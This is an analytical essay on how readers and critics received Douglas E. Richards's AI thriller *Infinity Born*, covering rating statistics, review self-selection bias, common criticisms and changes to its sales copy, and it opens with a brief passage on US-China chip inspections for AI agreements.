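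Kokotajlo would prefer an agreement between the United States and China that does not depend on trust. Each side would worry that the other had a secret data centre full of self-improving AIs, so inspectors would need to track the specialised chips that AI runs on. If they could account for a very large majority of the chips, any hidden data centre would be too small to be a huge threat. Kokotajlo thinks it would be relatively easy to tell where chips are and whether they are on. It is harder to tell whether they are training a new model or only running an old one, and harder still to do so without exposing state secrets.

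Inspections like these could solve the problem of the two teams who would both gain from complete safety but can't trust each other to keep to it. However, anyone who counts a rival's chips also learns a good deal about its capability. If the agreement later broke down, both sides would go back to racing with a clearer idea of how close they were.

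## How readers received it

Most people who have rated *Infinity Born* liked it. In March 2026 its average rating on Goodreads was 4.21, from 3,360 five-star ratings, 2,660 four-star, 1,013 three-star, 238 two-star and 98 one-star. More than four in five people gave it at least four stars, and fewer than one in twenty gave it one or two. Its averages were a little lower on smaller sites. On LibraryThing, where 88 members had listed the book by June 2026, the average was 3.89, and on Hardcover it was 3.7 in November 2025, from only 12 ratings. Amazon had 9,562 reviews by January 2026, according to the price-tracking site eReaderIQ.

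### Who gives the stars

These averages are a poor guide to what readers in general would think, because the people who rated the book weren't a random sample. Li and Hitt (2007) point out in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* that a new book's first buyers are often fans of the author's earlier ones. Fans tend to rate it higher than other people would, so the average can be misleading even if every rating is honest.

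In Li and Hitt's model, each reader forms one opinion before buying (how appealing the author and subject are) and another after reading (how good the book is). People buy if the first opinion is high enough. If the two opinions tend to go together, the buyers' average rating is too high by

bias = correlation × spread × keenness

Here the correlation is between the two opinions, the spread is the standard deviation of everyone's opinions about quality, and keenness is how many standard deviations the buyers' enthusiasm lies above the general average. Suppose only the keenest quarter of possible readers buy the book. If enthusiasm is spread evenly across the population, as the model assumes, that quarter is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of one star, the ratings come out about 0.65 stars too high, so 4.21 from the buyers would mean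 roughly 3.6 from everyone. These inputs are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for *Infinity Born*, but the error could easily be larger than the gap between the Goodreads and LibraryThing ratings.

The written reviews show some signs of this. Of those Goodreads displays first, the five from May and early June 2017 are all favourable, and at least three of the reviewers already knew Richards's work. The first hostile ones date from 11 August. Sebastian Hetman, who gave the book one star that November, was new to Richards's work and planned not to read any more of it.

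Li and Hitt would also expect the average rating to fall as less devoted readers arrive, but it hasn't. In 2020, the Goodreads reviewer Norm Davis jokingly gave the book 4.17 stars, which was apparently its average at the time, from about 5,000 ratings. The average has since risen slightly. Goodreads showed 7,268 ratings in January 2026, and the 101 added by March averaged 4.3. Perhaps most people who pick up a nine-year-old thriller are reading everything Richards has written. Davis had bought eleven of the e-books and the matching audiobooks.

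Goodreads has another problem, which is that some reviewers get something in return for a review. Hu, Diesner, Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *Who Decides What is Read on Goodreads?*, collected 331,211 reviews whose writers said so themselves, and warn against treating reviews on such sites as a direct record of what readers think. The reviews of *Infinity Born* that Goodreads displays first contain no such admission, and one reviewer, Alex, mentions having paid 99p. (Alex thought the book was poor but worth the money.)

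### The ideas and the explaining

Admirers and critics both describe the novel as heavy on explanation. Paul DiBara, who welcomed this, found the book provocative and fast-paced, and calls it "the delivery system" for a survey of AI meant to inform readers and make them think. Hetman objects that a third of it is one long essay. Another reader, Neil, complains of a "giant explainathon" and would have preferred an actual essay on future technology.

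Some readers criticised the writing but praised the story or ideas. Bon Tom thought the writing could pass for "average at best" but forgave it because the story was exceptional. A listener on Audible nearly gave up after a few chapters, decided that "the concepts are better than the writing", and grudgingly gave the book five stars. A high rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reader admired the book as a novel.

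Praise for the science often comes from people who don't usually read about it. Maria Park praised Richards for making quantum physics and AI easy for a layperson to follow, and an early reviewer learned from the book that Siri and Amazon's Echo were already forms of AI. Several readers especially liked the appendix. Fabi called it her favourite part, Terry thought it was as good as the story, and TitaniumTi, who disliked most of the novel, found the notes more interesting than the rest of it.

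Fred M. complains that the book has too many ideas. The action has to stop while somebody explains each one, and a chase between a genius and a bounty hunter seems minor next to inventions on that scale.

### Clever characters and no danger

The other common complaints are about character and suspense. Rick thought Richards got the technology right, but he never felt the main characters were in jeopardy and found that the action too often played out as conversations. He also disliked how characters spelled out their motives, and wished Richards had trusted readers more. Ben made a similar complaint about the heroes' constant hidden plans.

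The blogger Daniel Cassman made the opposite complaint in a November 2017 review. Nearly everyone in the novel is supposed to be brilliant, yet they keep overlooking things that any reasonably intelligent person would notice. Cassman says he is usually easy to fool, but here he could tell from each blunder where the plot was going. Both complaints come from the difficulty of writing about geniuses. There is no suspense if their plans always work, but when they make a stupid mistake, readers suspect that the author needed it for the plot.

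Readers disagreed about whether the book was predictable. Dustin praised its "dark hallways and surprises", and the fan on Rambling Readers was thoroughly confused by the opening and delighted when everything connected. Jen Stowe thought the pieces fitted too perfectly. Some of this is a matter of taste, but familiarity with Richards's other books may matter too. 5ngela found this one more straightforward than the others and preferred *Split Second*, while Pep, who had read a lot of them, thought they had all become rather similar.

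### Cassman and the school paper

Cassman wrote the most detailed hostile review. He found the concepts fascinating but thought Richards had carried out none of them well, and wrote that the book seemed to be by someone who understood little about computer science or espionage. He knew that Richards was a trained scientist and wondered whether Richards had simplified things for a lay audience.

Cassman makes a good argument for why this matters. Readers of a thriller set a few decades from now are meant to imagine the events happening to them, so it has to take place in a world they recognise. Far-future stories such as *Star Trek* don't have to resemble ordinary life, and a satire can use science fiction for another purpose. Cassman thought the world of this thriller was a caricature, but he doesn't give an example of a technical mistake, so it is hard to judge who is right when Rick says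 the reverse.

Cassman complains that the narrator tells readers what the characters feel, and he lost count of how often somebody said something "wryly". The word also bothered an Audible listener, more so because the heroine is called Riley. Cassman compares the characters to ones a player creates at the start of a video game, with different skills but the same personality. Humanity's fate depends on them, but he finds that their moral struggles reveal almost nothing about them.

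Finally, he calls the treatment of the big issues "superficial and brusque". The questions Richards raises at the start get little attention later, and the resolution did not satisfy him.

CHHS News, the student paper at Clover Hill, gave the same book four stars. Its reviewer, James Rioux, admits that the writing is stiff when Richards explains a concept and that the characters can sound rigid, but he finds them well developed and relatable. He calls the story "essentially a backdrop" for the ideas, as it often is in science fiction, and says the simple dialogue makes them accessible. He recommends the book to fans of Tom Clancy's spy thrillers and notes that readers don't have to learn a new vocabulary, as they do with *Dune*.

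Rioux and Cassman both notice the stiffness but disagree about whether it matters. Cassman is more convincing about the characters, because Rioux gives no example of what makes them relatable. But Rioux kept thinking about the technology after reading the book, as Richards intended, and a reader new to the subject is a better judge of whether the book achieves that than someone who already knows it.

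A book can explain too much and still be superficial, because explaining how a technology works is different from arguing about whether anyone should use it. Chris Bull complained that the arguments for the characters' deeds were thin, which suggests that Richards did much more explaining than arguing. Doug Branscombe, however, thought the book covered the moral questions from several perspectives.

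The novel leaves open how immortal people would avoid overcrowding, and this kept distracting Fabi from a story she otherwise liked. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and even with no deaths the population would never reach twice the size of the first generation. If every couple had two, every new generation would add as many people as the first. Immortality would therefore probably require either limits on having children or mass migration to Jordan's colonies. A novel could get a good deal of drama out of that choice.

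### Richards's defence

Richards knows about the complaint that he explains too much. In the 2022 interview with Torre, he said he used to worry about it because writers are constantly told to show, not tell. He decided that every such rule is good until somebody breaks it and has a bestseller. He said that critics occasionally object to the amount of science, but "95%" of people tell him they love it, and he would get more criticism if he cut it down. Still, he called himself "way over the top" and advised most writers to be subtler.

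This is hard to fault as a commercial decision. But the 95% figure has the same weakness as the star ratings as evidence about readers, and to a greater degree, because people who write to an author are mostly fans. In his reply, Richards also addresses only the amount of explanation, while Rick objected to its delivery through dialogue. Richards told Torre that he often explains things this way because so many of his characters are experts. Readers' love of the science also doesn't address Cassman's criticism that the book neglects the moral questions.

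Richards had written a long-winded villain before *Infinity Born*. In a mostly favourable review of *The Cure*, his 2013 novel about psychopaths, Kirkus Reviews made fun of a villain who is about to commit murder but gives a long explanatory speech instead. Four years later, Fabi described the villain of *Infinity Born* as "over-pontificating".

### The missing critics

Searches of the trade press, recent news coverage and the AI safety forum LessWrong found no review of *Infinity Born*, though one may exist, particularly in a newspaper from 2017. The trade press probably didn't review it because Richards published it himself. Kirkus and Publishers Weekly both reviewed *The Cure*, which he published with Tor. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (2013) thought it unusual but uneven and warned that some readers would dislike the mixture of thriller and science fiction.

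Publishers Weekly also reviewed *The Singularity Race*, a similar thriller by Mark de Castrique in which a tech billionaire finances research towards self-aware AI and assassins attack a scientific conference. The reviewer found the premise clever but complained that de Castrique doesn't follow through on the big ideas behind it. Cassman came to much the same verdict on Richards. A chase needs constant movement, so perhaps neither writer could pause the story long enough to develop a proper argument.

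The sales copy for *Infinity Born* quotes professional praise for Richards's other work. It calls him "a worthy successor to Michael Crichton", a line from SFBook's *The Cure* (2013). It also repeats the thriller writer Douglas Preston's promise that Richards can keep people turning pages all night. In The Big Thrill's *The Cure by Douglas E. Richards* (2013), Preston's sentence is about *The Cure*. The copy applies both compliments to Richards in general, but a hurried buyer could easily take them as reviews of *Infinity Born*.

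### A new sales pitch

The rest of the copy has changed since 2017. The version on AbeBooks and Walmart that opens with ChatGPT must have been written after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot.

| | Original copy | ChatGPT version |
|---|---|---|
| The sabotaged project | DARPA's | America's |
| Who is racing | "power players around the world" | countries |
| What the winner gets | not stated | dominance of the globe |
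| Claim to realism | "Ripped from tomorrow's headlines" | "scientifically accurate" |

In the original blurb, the competitors could include companies, criminals or a rich genius. The new one describes a race between nations and explicitly promises the winner dominance. That promise may be older than ChatGPT, since the German edition's blurb includes it without mentioning the chatbot, and one reader had reviewed the translation by December 2021. But the German blurb could also have changed since then.

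A third version, on eReaderIQ in January 2026, sets the story "in the age of ChatGPT" and describes a race for "godlike intelligence", but omits the line about dominance. Audible was still using the original in April 2026. All three versions contrast the right hands with the wrong ones and place the tipping point just around the corner, as the copy has done since 2017.

It is hard to tell whether the new pitch has changed how people read the book. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Patrick thought a sentient computer unlikely "anytime soon". Of the reviews Goodreads displays first, the two most recent are Dustin's from 2023 and Stowe's from 2024. Dustin couldn't put the book down and Stowe kept wanting it to end, but neither mentioned AI.
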